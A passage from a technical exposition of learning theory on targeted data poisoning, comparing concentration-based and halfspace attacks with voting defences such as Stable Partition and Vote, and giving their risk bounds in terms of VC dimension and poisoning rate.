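p ≤ e^(−2μ²/n), and therefore μ ≤ √(n/2) · √ln(1/p).

On the other side of the mean, f exceeds μ by √(n/2) · √ln(1/q) or more for at most a share q of samples. Adding the two distances shows that all but a share q of samples become bad after at most

√(n/2) · (√ln(1/p) + √ln(1/q))

changes. For n = 10,000 and p = q = 0.01, √(n/2) is about 70.7 and each of the other roots is about 2.146. The total is about 304 changes. By altering 3% of the data, the adversary turns a 1% chance of error at x into a 99% chance.

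Mahloujifar and colleagues use Talagrand's inequality to obtain √(n · ln(1/(pq))), which equals the formula above when p = q and is slightly larger otherwise. They use McDiarmid's inequality for a version with an average budget. In the example, an average of about 152 changes is enough to make the learner err at x on every sample.

The budget depends little on how rare the error was. If p were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the adversary would need 415 changes instead of 304. As the dataset grows, the adversary needs more changes, but they make up a smaller share of the data. With a million examples and p = q = 0.01, it needs about 3,035 changes, or 0.3% of the data.

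Every example the adversary inserts can have the correct label, because the adversary moves the training data to the nearest bad sample, and every bad sample is one that D could have produced. Checking each label would therefore not reveal the attack.

Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast this with earlier attacks in which the examples the adversary could alter were chosen at random. Those attacks raised the error only in proportion to the share of examples altered. An adversary who can choose which examples to alter can raise the error much more with the same number of changes.

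The argument also works for other kinds of failure. The bad event could be that the learned hypothesis has an overall error above 5%; the attack then destroys the learner's confidence 1 − δ instead of one prediction. For a randomized learner with hidden random bits, a sample can be called bad if training on it gives an error at x with probability above one half.

The adversary may need far fewer than 304 changes against a particular learner. Suppose the bank trains on 10,000 records and places its cutoff in the middle of the gap. An applicant for whom p is 1% then ranks only about 0.02 percentage points above the true cutoff. Replacing the four or so records just above the cutoff is usually enough to get that applicant refused. But no deterministic learner can withstand many more changes than the formula gives, and the coin example, which needs 233 changes, shows that the formula is not far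 from the best possible bound.

### Finding the changes in reasonable time

The proof shows that a nearby bad sample exists but not how to find it. Random changes to the data will almost never produce one, because bad samples may be extremely rare even among nearby samples. The search might therefore be too hard for a real adversary, much as the difficulty of factoring large numbers protects some encrypted messages.

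Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that this hope fails when the error has a constant initial probability. Their attack runs in polynomial time and raises that probability to nearly 1 by replacing on the order of √n examples. It works online, so the adversary decides whether to replace each example before seeing the later ones. It treats the learner as a black box and again uses only correctly labelled examples. Their analysis did not cover initial probabilities below about 1/√n, which is 1% for a sample of 10,000.

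Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this restriction. Their algorithm makes on the order of √(n · ln(1/(pq))) changes, which matches the existence proof up to a constant factor, and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/p and 1/q. It goes through the sample in order and tracks the chance that the finished sample will be bad, given the examples fixed so far. The adversary can estimate this chance by completing the sample at random many times, training the learner on each completion and checking its prediction at x. Whether the algorithm replaces an example depends on the factor by which that example changes the chance.

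Working with factors matters when p is small. If the chance of a bad sample is one in a million, an example that doubles it adds only another millionth, but twenty such doublings raise the chance to nearly 1.

Etesami and colleagues also proved that simpler methods need exponentially many trials if they either fix all their trial samples in advance or only test samples within the permitted number of changes. An efficient attack has to examine samples far from the original, even though the sample it finally uses is close.

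To carry out the attack, the adversary must be able to draw fresh examples from D and retrain the learner many times, and the running time grows as p shrinks. If the learner takes a week to train, even a polynomial-time attack can take too long to be practical. But the result rules out a general defence based on computational hardness whenever p is at least one over some polynomial in n.

### Why voting withstands the attack

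A budget of n^0.7 is sublinear, so every PAC-learnable class stays learnable against it. For large n, this budget also far exceeds the small multiple of √n that the attack needs when p = 0.01, so the attack may seem to contradict the learnability results.

This is because p is specific to one test point and can differ greatly between points. The inequality for μ also implies that if the adversary needs more than b changes on average to spoil the prediction at x, then p must be below e^(−2b²/n). A learner that protects a point against many more than √n changes must therefore almost never err there on clean data. With n = 1,000,000 and b = 10,000, the chance of error must be below e^(−200).

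Voting can make p this small. In the bank example, with 10,000 parts of 100 records, suppose each model errs on an applicant with probability at most one third. By Hoeffding's inequality, at least half of the models are wrong with probability at most e^(−2t/36), which is about e^(−555). At that value of p, the concentration argument guarantees that the adversary succeeds on 99% of samples only if it can make about 18,000 changes, and the bank's adversary can make 100. If at least two thirds of the models are right about the applicant, reversing the vote takes at least 1,667 changes, because at least that many votes must switch.

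These applicants are the large majority. The average error of a single model is 0.5%, so at most 1.5% of applicants can have a model error probability above one third. Near the cutoff, p may be 1% or even 50%, and the attack succeeds with few changes. The learnability theorem allows this because it only requires vulnerable points to be a small share of the population.

A low clean error does not ensure that p is small at most points. A bank might find almost the right cutoff from 99% of samples but refuse everyone after training on the other 1%. Its clean error is about 0.5%, since half of the applicants should be refused anyway, and the PAC definition allows this when δ is 1%. But p is about 1% for every applicant who should be approved, so with 10,000 records, 304 changes are enough to have any given one of them refused on 99% of samples, which puts nearly half of all applicants at risk.

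This bank and the voting bank can have similar average error on clean data. But this bank's errors come from rare samples that spoil half of all predictions at once, while the voting bank's errors fall on a few applicants close to the cutoff and change little from one sample to the next. Training one model on clean data and measuring its error would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

Hanneke and colleagues make the same distinction about the concentration attacks, which can raise the error at a specific test point from, say, 1% to 50%. The theorems do not determine what share of the population is vulnerable to them. Etesami and colleagues likewise see no conflict between these attacks and defences against untargeted poisoning, because those defences limit the overall error of a hypothesis or estimate the parameters of a distribution, whereas the attacks make one chosen bad event likely.

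The accuracy of the individual models limits these constructions to sublinear budgets. Concentration is not the obstacle, since a vote among many parts can keep p tiny under larger budgets too. When the adversary controls a fixed share η of the data, parts of size √(n/b) contain 1/√η examples whatever n is, or ten examples at η = 1%. Hanneke and colleagues choose the part size differently for this case, but it still cannot grow with n, because the adversary must not be able to reach most of the parts. Collecting more data then adds more models to the vote without making any of them more accurate.

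## Fixed-fraction attacks on halfspaces

When the adversary can change a fixed share of the data, an ordinary learner can become more vulnerable as it receives more examples. Gao and colleagues prove this for *homogeneous halfspaces*, classifiers that label a point by which side of a hyperplane through the origin it lies on. In three dimensions this class has a VC dimension of only 3, so it is easy to learn without an adversary. But for any fixed poisoning rate η, however small, there is a distribution on which an adversary can fool every sufficiently accurate learner at nearly every test point.

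### Two circles with opposite labels

The inputs lie on two horizontal circles of radius 1, one at height 1 and the other at height −1. The distribution D is uniform over the two circles, so each has probability 1/2. Points on the upper circle have label 1 and points on the lower circle have label 0, so the horizontal plane through the origin separates the two classes.

Suppose the test point p is on the upper circle. The adversary then does the following:

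1. It takes the arc centred on p that has probability η/3 under D.
2. It takes the mirrored arc, which consists of the points −q for every q in the first arc. This arc lies on the far side of the lower circle and also has probability η/3.
3. It flips the label of every training example in either arc.

With η = 0.03, each arc spans 7.2 degrees and has probability 1%. In a sample of 10,000, the adversary flips about 200 labels and is allowed to flip up to 300. The standard deviation of the number of flips is about 14, so the adversary will almost never need more than 300.

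A homogeneous halfspace fits the altered data perfectly. A tilted plane through the origin can cross the upper circle at the arc's two endpoints, separating the arc from the rest of that circle. If q is on one side of this plane, −q is on the other, so the plane also separates the mirrored arc from the rest of the lower circle and gives that arc the opposite label from the upper one. The adversary therefore has to flip both arcs.

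To check this, let p = (1, 0, 1) and let φ be half the angle that the arc spans. Take the halfspace that assigns 1 to a point (u, v, z) when z · cos φ > u. A point on the upper circle at angle t from p has z = 1 and u = cos t, so it gets label 1 exactly when t > φ. On the lower circle, z = −1, and only the points within angle φ of (−1, 0, −1) get label 1. The halfspace therefore produces the altered labels on both circles.

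The new plane is tilted by about 45 degrees, yet it changes the labels of only 2% of points. A smaller tilt changes no labels, because the plane still passes between the circles. In the bank example, an applicant far from the cutoff was safe because many records lay between the applicant and the cutoff. Here every point is far from the boundary, but there are no examples in between.

### Why accurate learners follow the altered labels

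No learner can distinguish the altered sample from a clean sample of another distribution, D′, which has the same inputs as D but takes its labels from the tilted plane. A learner that PAC-learns halfspaces must be accurate on D′, which requires it to misclassify p.

For a learner that minimises disagreements (*empirical risk minimisation*), the attack works once the sample has an example in each half of the flipped arc. A halfspace that still assigned 1 to p would have to assign 0 to the examples on either side of p. It would then assign 1 to only a tiny arc of the upper circle around p and mislabel nearly all other upper examples.

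On the two circles, the adversary can defeat this learner without controlling a fixed share of the data. It can flip the nearest example on each side of p, along with any examples on the mirrored arc between them. That arc contains two examples on average, so about four flips spoil a typical prediction, whether the sample has ten thousand examples or ten million. The voting learner from the previous section would resist this attack, because four flips reach at most a few of its parts. Defeating every accurate learner requires larger arcs.

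For proper learners, the argument uses only the geometry of halfspaces. The points that a halfspace labels 0 on the upper circle form a single arc. If that arc excludes p, it covers at most half of the flipped arc, unless it covers nearly the whole circle and mislabels almost every point on it. The same holds on the lower circle. A halfspace that labels p correctly therefore has an error of at least η/3 on D′, which is 1% when η = 0.03. Gao and colleagues assume the learner's error is at most η/4, which rules out all such halfspaces.

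An improper learner could get around this by learning the altered labels, finding the short arc whose labels don't fit the rest of the circle, and restoring the old label in a tiny interval at the arc's centre. Its error on D′ would hardly change, but it would always classify p correctly, since p is always at the centre.

The adversary can prevent this by centring a new arc of the same length at a random point in the original arc. The new arc still contains p, but p is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The result is the same as if the adversary had first chosen a random pair of mirrored arcs and the test point had then been drawn at random from them. The altered sample depends only on the arcs, so it contains no information about where in them the test point lies. To have a good chance of being right about p, the learner would have to restore the old labels on much of the arcs, which would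 make it inaccurate on D′.

### How accurate the learner has to be

The theorem has a parameter σ, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the sample is large enough for the learner to have an error of at most

ησ/6

with probability at least 1 − σ/2, whichever halfspace labels the data. The attack can then fail in two ways. The learner may miss this accuracy, which has probability at most σ/2. Or p may fall in the part of the arc where the learned hypothesis keeps the old label. That part has probability at most ησ/6 under D′ and the whole arc has probability η/3, so p falls in it with probability at most (ησ/6)/(η/3) = σ/2.

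The attack therefore fails with probability at most σ over the random sample and test point, apart from the tiny chance that the arcs contain more examples than the budget allows. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − √σ over the sample, the adversarial risk is at least 1 − √σ.

For η = 0.03 and σ = 0.01, the required error is 0.03 · 0.01/6 = 0.00005, or one mistake in 20,000. If a learner reaches this error with probability 99.5%, an adversary who flips 3% of the labels can spoil at least 99% of test points on average over samples, and at least 90% of test points on at least 90% of samples.

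Such accuracy is achievable for this class. Hanneke and colleagues cite a classical learner whose average error is at most d/(n + 1), so with d = 3, about 60,000 examples reduce it to 0.00005. If the adversary controls a smaller share of the data, the learner must be more accurate before the guarantee applies, but it will reach that accuracy with enough data. With a fixed poisoning rate, the adversarial risk of every PAC learner on this distribution approaches 1 as n grows.

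The adversary needs the position of the test point and the power to relabel examples near that point and near its mirror image. It doesn't need to know which learner it faces or to retrain anything, so hiding the learner's random bits is no defence. The concentration attacks of the previous section needed fewer changes, but they depended on estimating how the learner would respond to many other samples.

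### Small errors that together cover every point

When η = 0.03, each altered halfspace mislabels only 2% of points. But the adversary picks the 2% after seeing the test point, and every point has its own arc. Fifty arcs of 7.2 degrees cover the upper circle, and their mirrored arcs cover the lower one. The fifty corresponding halfspaces are each 98% accurate, but at least one of them mislabels each point.

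For thresholds on a line, knowing the test point only doubled the share of points at risk. Here it multiplies that share by fifty.

If an untargeted adversary corrupts one example in a thousand, a suitable learner's error stays on the order of 0.1%. A targeted adversary with the same budget raises the risk of a learner that would be highly accurate on clean data to nearly 1.

A learner can resist this attack only if it is too inaccurate to learn arcs of this size. The attack fails with probability at most the learner's average error on the altered distributions divided by 2η/3, the total probability of the two arcs. To keep its average adversarial risk at or below 1/2, a learner must therefore have an average clean error of at least η/3 for some labelling. At a poisoning rate of 3%, this minimum is 1%, however much data the learner has. Under a sublinear budget the minimum shrinks to zero,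 so the attack does not conflict with the positive results of the previous section.

Robustness therefore requires some inaccuracy, but the inaccuracy need not be large when η is small. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a learner built for a known poisoning rate η can keep its adversarial risk to the order of dη.

### Inputs spread evenly over a sphere

The two-circle distribution is artificial. Knowing the distribution of the inputs would not alone help a learner on the two circles, because the attack changes only labels. Where the inputs lie matters more. Gao and colleagues also study inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. (The class of homogeneous halfspaces in d dimensions has VC dimension d, so d denotes both.) A homogeneous halfspace classifies a point by its direction alone, so the results also apply to inputs from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread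 in every direction.

Think of the true boundary as the equator and of a point's angle from it, θ, as its latitude. Two hyperplanes at an angle θ to each other disagree on a share θ/π of the sphere. A hyperplane that puts a point of latitude θ on the wrong side must be tilted by at least θ, so it disagrees with about nθ/π examples in a clean sample. Each flip or replacement can shrink the true boundary's lead by two, as it did for the bank. To fool a learner that minimises disagreements, the adversary therefore needs about

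nθ/(2π)

changes, and with a budget of ηn it can reach the points whose latitude is below 2πη. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that is a band of 3.6 degrees on either side of the equator.

A band this narrow contains few points in three dimensions but can contain nearly all of them in high dimensions. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is typically about 1/√d. *Nearly all the area in a high-dimensional sphere is near the equator* illustrates this with histograms of the latitudes of 1,000 random points in 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 dimensions. In 3,000 dimensions, 99% of points lie within about 2.7 degrees of the equator.

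The next table gives the share of points inside the 3.6-degree band. For large samples, this share is the adversarial risk of the disagreement-minimising learner when the adversary can change 1% of the data.

| Dimension d | Share of points at risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

An untargeted adversary with the same budget can cause at most about 2% error in any of these dimensions. The distribution matters as much as the dimension. In three dimensions, an adversary who can change 3% of the data puts about 19% of points on the sphere at risk, compared with practically all points on the two circles.

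### Budgets of order n/√d

Because typical latitudes are of order 1/√d, Gao and colleagues write the budget as b = cn/√d and ask which values of c are harmless and which are ruinous. For small c, they prove that minimising disagreements gives a certified correctness of at least

1 − 2√(2π) · c − √(2πd) · ε

at budget b, where ε is an allowance for sampling error. The proof bounds the area of the band around the equator by the area of a cylinder that wraps around it, which shows that a share of at most θ√(2d/π) of the sphere lies within latitude θ. Setting θ to 2πη + πε gives the formula. With c = 1/502 and ε = c/(100√d), the learner correctly labels and certifies about 99% of points. The learner is proper and deterministic, whereas the general constructions for sublinear budgets needed either hidden random bits or a vote that usually falls outside the class.

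This is a small budget. In 100 dimensions, c = 1/502 means that the adversary may change one example in 5,020.

At c = 20, by contrast, an adversary who only flips labels can spoil at least 99% of points, on at least 99% of samples, for any proper learner that is accurate enough without an attack. The adversary tilts the true boundary until it reaches the test point, tilts it by the same angle again, and flips the labels of all the examples the boundary has swept over. The new boundary fits the altered data perfectly, so a proper learner that is accurate on such data should end up near it, with the test point on the wrong side.

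This proof needs a small repair. Gao and colleagues assume a learner with error at most 6/√d. When the test point is close to the equator, the double tilt sweeps over less than a 6/√d fraction of the data, so the learner could ignore the flipped labels and still meet this error bound. The repair is to have the adversary always tilt the boundary by an angle that uses most of its budget, so that the learner can no longer ignore the flipped labels.

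The condition c = 20 describes a small share of the data only in very high dimensions, because η = 20/√d:

| Dimension d | Poisoning rate at c = 20 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 100% |
| 40,000 | 10% |
| 4,000,000 | 1% |

Most of the gap between 1/502 and 20 comes from the proof for large c. In high dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator, multiplied by √d, is approximately standard normal. The disagreement-minimising learner is therefore wrong on 99% of points when c is about 0.41, which is a poisoning rate of 1% in roughly 1,700 dimensions. Against any proper learner whose clean error is close to zero, c of about 0.82 is enough for the same effect, or 1% in roughly 6,700 dimensions. But 1/502 is almost exact for the disagreement-minimising learner, because a cylinder closely fits a thin band around the equator.

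### A certificate that depends on a representative sample

The certificate on the sphere comes from a single angle. The learner measures the angle θ between the test point and its own boundary and outputs

k = (θ/(2π) − ε/2) · n,

or zero if θ/π is below 2η + ε. The first term is the number of changes worked out above, and the second allows for sampling error. The proof measures θ from the true boundary, however, and the learner knows only its own, which may be off by an angle of up to πε. A safe certificate therefore subtracts ε instead of ε/2.

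The certificate is valid only if the sample is *ε-representative*, meaning that every halfspace's error on the sample is within ε of its error on D. For a test point at latitude 36 degrees and a sample of 10,000, about 2,000 examples should lie between the equator and a hyperplane tilted just far enough to mislabel that point, so the certificate is about 1,000. If an unlucky sample had only 100 examples there, about 50 changes could alter the prediction, but the certificate would still be about 1,000 because the formula uses the angle, not the actual number of examples in that region.

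A large enough clean sample is representative with high probability. By the usual rule, the required size is on the order of d/ε², which is about 25 trillion examples in 100 dimensions with the values of c and ε above. With roughly half the budget, c = 1/1,000, the learner can allow a much larger sampling error and still certify about 99% of points, so it needs only about 2.5 billion examples.

The learner cannot confirm from the data alone that its sample is representative, since that depends on the true error of every halfspace. It must also assume the correct input distribution. On the two circles, every point lies at 45 degrees to the horizontal plane. A learner that picked this plane and assumed inputs were uniform on the sphere would therefore certify each prediction against about 1,250 changes in a sample of 10,000, even though about four flips can overturn a typical prediction.

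## The smallest error when a fixed fraction is poisoned

The attack on the two circles does not rule out learners with a clean error of order η. Gao and colleagues left open how small the adversarial risk of such a learner can be when an adversary changes a fixed fraction η of the examples, say 1%. Hanneke and colleagues showed that in the realizable case, the lowest achievable risk for a class of VC dimension d is of order dη.

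The proof consists of an upper and a lower bound. Every class has a deterministic learner whose average adversarial risk is at most 42ηd on every realizable distribution, for any n ≥ 1/η. (With fewer examples, the budget ηn is less than one, so the adversary can't change anything.) Conversely, for nearly every class and for every learner, some realizable distribution forces a risk of at least the smaller of ηd/32 and 1/100.

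The unavoidable error against an untargeted adversary is only of order η, so knowing the test point lets the adversary raise this error by a factor of d in the worst case.

### Stable Partition and Vote

The learner of Hanneke and colleagues, which they call Stable Partition and Vote, takes the poisoning rate η and an ordinary learner as inputs. It works as follows:

1. Split the sample into about 7ηn consecutive parts of about 1/(7η) examples each.
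2. Train the ordinary learner on each part.
3. Predict by majority vote.

Stable Partition and Vote uses the same vote that Gao and colleagues used for sublinear budgets, but with a different part size. If n = 100,000 and η = 0.1%, the adversary can change b = 100 examples. Stable Partition and Vote then makes 700 parts of about 143 examples, while the earlier rule of √(nb) parts gives 3,162 parts of about 32. If n grows and η stays the same, the learner makes more parts, but each still has about 143 examples.

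The ordinary learner has to do well on such small parts. Hanneke and colleagues use the *one-inclusion graph* learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). Given m labelled examples and a test point x, this learner lists every way the class can label the m + 1 points and draws an edge between any two labellings that differ at exactly one point. It then gives every edge a direction, without using the training labels. If the training examples leave both labels for x possible, an edge connects the two resulting labellings, and the learner predicts the label that x has in the labelling the edge points to.

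The directions can be chosen so that at most d edges point away from any labelling. If each of the m + 1 points is held out in turn, the learner errs on a point only when an edge points away from the true labelling there, which happens for at most d points. The points are all independent draws from D, so each was equally likely to be the test point, and the learner's average error is at most d/(m + 1).

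For example, thresholds can label three points on a line in four ways: 000, 001, 011 and 111. These labellings form a chain with three edges. If every edge points toward 111, at most one edge leaves each labelling, so the average error after two training examples is at most 1/3.

The drawback is computing time, because the learner builds a new graph for every part and every test point. With d = 3 and 144 points, a graph can have up to 497,785 labellings. Learners that output any hypothesis consistent with their data can be much faster, but their general error guarantee has an extra logarithmic factor.

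### The upper bound

The proof is shorter than the one for sublinear budgets and does not use Hoeffding's inequality. Let ε_m be the ordinary learner's average error after training on one part of m clean examples. Averaged over samples and test points, the share of wrong votes on clean data is also ε_m. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least 1/6 of the votes are wrong is at most 6ε_m.

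The adversary's ηn changes reach at most ηn of the roughly 7ηn parts, which is at most 1/6 of them even after rounding. If fewer than 1/6 of the votes were wrong on the clean sample, fewer than 1/3 are wrong after any attack within the budget, and the majority is still right. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

6ε_m ≤ 6 · d/(m + 1) ≤ 42ηd.

With d = 3 and η = 0.1%, each part has an average error of at most about 2.1%, and the risk is at most 0.126. So an adversary who changes 100 of the 100,000 examples can cause wrong predictions on at most 12.6% of test points.

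For a fixed η, the bound does not depend on n, so it is still 12.6% with ten million examples and a budget of 10,000. But if the budget stays at 100 while the data grows, η shrinks and the bound falls in proportion to 1/n. For thresholds, 420,000 examples are enough to keep the average risk at 1% against 100 changes. The subsampling learner for sublinear budgets, which trains on √(n/b) examples, would need about four million for the same guarantee.

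Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 42. Their proof allows only one third of the votes to be wrong, although the majority vote is correct as long as fewer than half are wrong. Using the one-half threshold instead, the risk with t parts is at most ε_m divided by (1/2 − b/t). The table applies this bound to n = 100,000, b = 100 and d = 3.

| Parts | Examples per part | Share of votes within reach | Error per part, at most | Risk, at most |
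|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 400 | 40% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 250 | 25% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 700 | about 143 | 14% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 2,000 | 50 | 5% | 5.9% | 13% |
| 3,162 | about 32 | 3% | 9% | 20% |

The adversary can affect a large share of the votes if there are few parts, but each model has too little data if there are many. The best choice is about 4ηn parts, which lowers the general bound from 42ηd to about 16ηd when the budget is not tiny. The √(nb) rule in the last row does worst here because its error per part is of order d√η, not dη.

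Even 16ηd can be far above the true risk. Suppose the bank from the earlier sections has 100,000 records, splits them into 700 parts and places each part's cutoff in the middle of the gap between the two labels. By altering 100 parts, the adversary can move the median cutoff from the 50th percentile of the 700 cutoffs to about the 36th or the 64th. Since the cutoffs cluster tightly around the true one, this shift puts only about 0.24% of applicants at risk. For d = 1, 16ηd gives a bound of 1.6%, and the other bound is 4.2%.

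An operator has to choose η before training, and underestimating it can void the guarantee. With 700 parts, for example, the guarantee is lost if an adversary can change 350 examples, or 0.35% of the data, because those changes can affect half of the votes. Overestimating η is safer, but it makes the parts smaller and the models less accurate.

### The lower bound

To see where the factor d comes from, suppose a class can label 1,000 points in every possible way and D gives each point probability 0.1%. The adversary can relabel half the copies of any test point by changing about 0.05% of the data, as in the argument for nasty noise. The other 999 points are consistent with either label, so the learner can only guess and errs half the time.

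An untargeted adversary with the same budget could do this to only one of the 1,000 points, because it would have to divide its changes among all the points it wanted to spoil. The targeted adversary can use its whole budget on whichever point is tested.

When η is smaller than in this example, Hanneke and colleagues make most of the points rare, so that the budget still covers their copies. They take d points that the class can label in every way. Each of d − 1 points gets a probability of η/2, and the remaining point gets the rest. A fair coin decides each true label. The proof then multiplies three probabilities:

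- The test point is one of the rare points with probability η(d − 1)/2.
- A rare point has ηn/2 copies in the sample on average. By Markov's inequality, it has at most ηn copies at least half the time, and the adversary can then relabel all of them.
- If the adversary labels every copy 0, the sample contains no information about the true label, so any prediction is wrong with probability 1/2.

The product is η(d − 1)/8. Hanneke and colleagues use a slightly weaker last step and get η(d − 1)/16, which is at least ηd/32 when d is 2 or more. Hiding the learner's random bits from the adversary doesn't help the learner, because the adversary never uses them.

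This is an average over all labellings, so for each learner at least one labelling is this bad. Which one it is depends on the learner, since a learner that always outputs one fixed labelling has no risk when that labelling is true. (The printed theorem names the distribution before the learner, but the proof establishes the opposite order.)

When d = 1, there is no second point to hold the remaining probability, so the proof requires two hypotheses that agree on one input and disagree on another. Every class with at least three hypotheses contains such a pair, but a class containing only "always 0" and "always 1", for example, does not. In that class, every example identifies the true hypothesis, and the adversary would have to change about half the data.

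The limit of 1/100 applies once ηd exceeds 0.32. Above that value, the proof has the adversary use only part of its budget. The limit comes from the proof rather than the attack, since the risk in the 1,000-point example is about one half even though ηd is only 0.5.

Collecting more data does not lower the bound, because the number of copies of each rare point grows at the same rate as the budget. The worst labelling might change with n, but d points have only finitely many labellings, so at least one is bad for infinitely many sample sizes. The risk on the fixed distribution with that labelling therefore never falls below the bound permanently. Chornomaz and colleagues use the same argument for noisy labels.

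The constants 42 and 1/32 differ by a factor of 1,344. For d = 3 and η = 0.1%, the optimal worst-case risk could lie between 0.009% and 12.6%. Much of this gap comes from loose steps in the proofs. In a large sample, the rare points can each have a probability of almost 2η, and the adversary can relabel half of their copies, as in the example with 1,000 points. This raises the lower bound to nearly η(d − 1), provided that 2η(d − 1) is at most 1. With the upper bound of 16ηd, the range for the same d and η narrows to between about 0.2% and 4.8%, a factor of 24. The factor approaches 16 as d grows.

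Hanneke and colleagues listed the exact constant as an open problem in 2022. In 2025, Chornomaz and colleagues still gave the realizable rate only up to constant factors.

### Why this learner survives the two-circle attack

Homogeneous halfspaces in three dimensions have d = 3, so at η = 0.1% the upper bound limits the risk of Stable Partition and Vote to 12.6% on every realizable distribution, including the two circles. This may seem to contradict the result of Gao and colleagues, who showed that an adversary with the same budget can spoil nearly every prediction of an accurate learner on the two circles.

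The two results cover different learners. If an operator trains a single one-inclusion graph learner on 1.8 million examples, the learner's average clean error is at most one in 600,000, but the attack spoils more than 99% of test points. If the operator instead splits the examples into 12,600 parts of about 143, trains a learner on each part and takes a vote of their predictions, the attack spoils at most 12.6% of test points.

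The vote withstands the attack because most parts contain no flipped labels. The adversary flips the labels on two arcs with a total probability of 2η/3. A part with 1/(7η) examples therefore contains an average of 2/21, or about 0.095, examples from these arcs, whatever the value of η. More than 90% of the parts thus have no flipped labels, and their models vote as they would have without the attack.

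But on a clean distribution where the arcs' unusual labels were genuine, the same parts would also miss the arcs, and the vote would usually mislabel them. The argument behind the two-circle attack shows that any learner with a risk of at most 12.6% must have an average clean error of at least 0.058% over these distributions, about 350 times the error of the single learner trained on all the data. More data never removes this error while η stays fixed, so Stable Partition and Vote is not a PAC learner, and the theorem of Gao and colleagues does not apply to it.

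A learner cannot distinguish a genuine exception that covers much less than a share η of the data from one that an adversary has planted. An accurate learner accepts both, so it is wrong when an adversary plants an exception around the test point. Stable Partition and Vote rejects both. This leads to much less error, because rejecting a genuine exception causes errors only on the few test points inside it, while an adversary can plant an exception around almost any test point.

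### Worst-case points and points on a sphere

When inputs are uniform on a sphere, the risk of a learner that minimises disagreements grows only with √d. The risk is about 5√d · η as long as it is small. In 10,000 dimensions, an adversary who changes one example in 100,000 puts about 0.5% of test points at risk. On the worst distribution for the same class, the improved lower bound shows that every learner has a risk of at least about 10%.

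One such bad distribution puts all its probability on d perpendicular directions. A homogeneous halfspace can label these in any way, so the label in one direction gives no information about the label in another. To change the prediction in one direction, the adversary only has to outweigh the examples in that direction. On the sphere, it also has to outweigh the many examples elsewhere that a tilted hyperplane would mislabel.

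The dη rate thus applies to the worst distribution, and a particular learner may do much better on the data it is likely to be given. It is unclear whether √d · η is the best possible rate on the sphere, because the matching attack by Gao and colleagues covers only proper learners with small clean error, and a vote among small parts is neither proper nor especially accurate.

### Projecting the vote back into the class

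Stable Partition and Vote is improper. An operator has to store all the parts and run hundreds of models for each prediction, and the resulting rule may be hard to interpret. Hanneke and colleagues also give a version that outputs a single hypothesis from the class if the class has a finite *projection number*.

The idea is to find one hypothesis that agrees with the majority vote wherever the vote is lopsided, and to ignore the vote elsewhere. Given a finite collection of hypotheses and a number ℓ, the vote is lopsided at a point if fewer than 1/ℓ of the hypotheses disagree with the majority there. The projection number k_p is the smallest ℓ ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection, some hypothesis in the class matches the majority at all the lopsided points.

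For thresholds k_p = 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold. For halfspaces in the plane, 2 is not enough. A counterexample is the three halfspaces that contain a given triangle and are bounded by its sides. The majority assigns 1 to the triangle's centre, which lies in all three halfspaces, and 0 to a point just beyond a corner, which lies in only one. The centre lies inside the triangle formed by three such points, one beyond each corner, so no halfspace can separate it from them. With ℓ = 3, a halfspace has to match the majority only at points where all three halfspaces agree, and any of the three does.

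For halfspaces in m dimensions, k_p = m + 1, which equals their VC dimension d. A theorem by Paul Kirchberger explains why such a number exists. If no hyperplane separates two finite sets of points, then some m + 2 of those points cannot be separated either. Suppose the two sets come from labelling each point by the majority vote of the halfspaces, and less than a fraction 1/(m + 2) of the halfspaces disagree with the majority at each of these m + 2 points. Then at least one halfspace agrees with the majority at all of them and so separates them. This contradiction gives the weaker value m + 2 for finite sets of points, and a finer argument gives m + 1.

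The projection number can be infinite even for a class with d = 1, such as the hypotheses that assign 1 to exactly one input from an infinite set. The majority vote of many different such hypotheses is 0 on every input, with only a tiny share disagreeing on any one input, but no hypothesis in the class is 0 on every input.

The proper learner splits the data into about 5k_pηn parts of about 1/(5k_pη) examples each and trains a proper learner on each part. It then outputs a hypothesis from the class that agrees with the majority vote wherever fewer than 1/(2k_p) of the votes disagree with it. The proof is almost the same as before. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least 1/(4k_p) of the votes are wrong on clean data is at most 4k_pε_m. The adversary can change at most another 1/(4k_p) of the votes. Otherwise, then, fewer than 1/(2k_p) of the votes are wrong even after poisoning,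 so the majority is correct and the output matches it. The risk is therefore at most 4k_pε_m.

For halfspaces, each part can use a support vector machine, which picks the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest examples. Its average error on m clean examples is also at most d/(m + 1), which is below 5k_pηd here. With k_p = d, the bound on the risk becomes

4d · 5d · ηd = 20ηd³.

One factor of d comes from the error of the support vector machine, another from the parts being d times smaller, and the third from the vote needing much more than a bare majority. Choosing the part size more carefully, as before, lowers the constant from 20 to about 4 but leaves the d³ unchanged.

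Because the bound grows with the cube of d, it is useful only in low dimensions or for very small η. For halfspaces in the plane and η = 0.1%, the bound is 54%, compared with 12.6% for the improper vote. At the same η, the cubic bound exceeds 100% in three dimensions, where d = 4, while the improper bound stays below 100% until d = 24.

It isn't known whether this extra error is unavoidable for proper learners. The lower bound for them is the same as for all learners, of order dη, and Hanneke and colleagues left the correct dependence on d open.

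Chornomaz and colleagues have since provided another way to stay inside the class. They built a proper randomized learner for noisy labels, but its guarantee also covers the realizable case, where its risk is at most

36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)),

as long as the adversary cannot see its random bits. It works for every class of finite VC dimension, including those with an infinite projection number. Apart from constants and the logarithm, √(dη) is smaller than d³η whenever η is above 1/d⁵. With the published constants, though, this bound is below 100% only if dη is less than about four in a million, and it beats 20ηd³ for halfspaces only when d is above about 100.

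## Noisy labels and the need for randomness

The guarantee of order dη holds only in the realizable case. With noisy labels, an adversary can defeat every deterministic learner, even if it can corrupt only a vanishing share of the data. Randomized learners can still come close to OPT.

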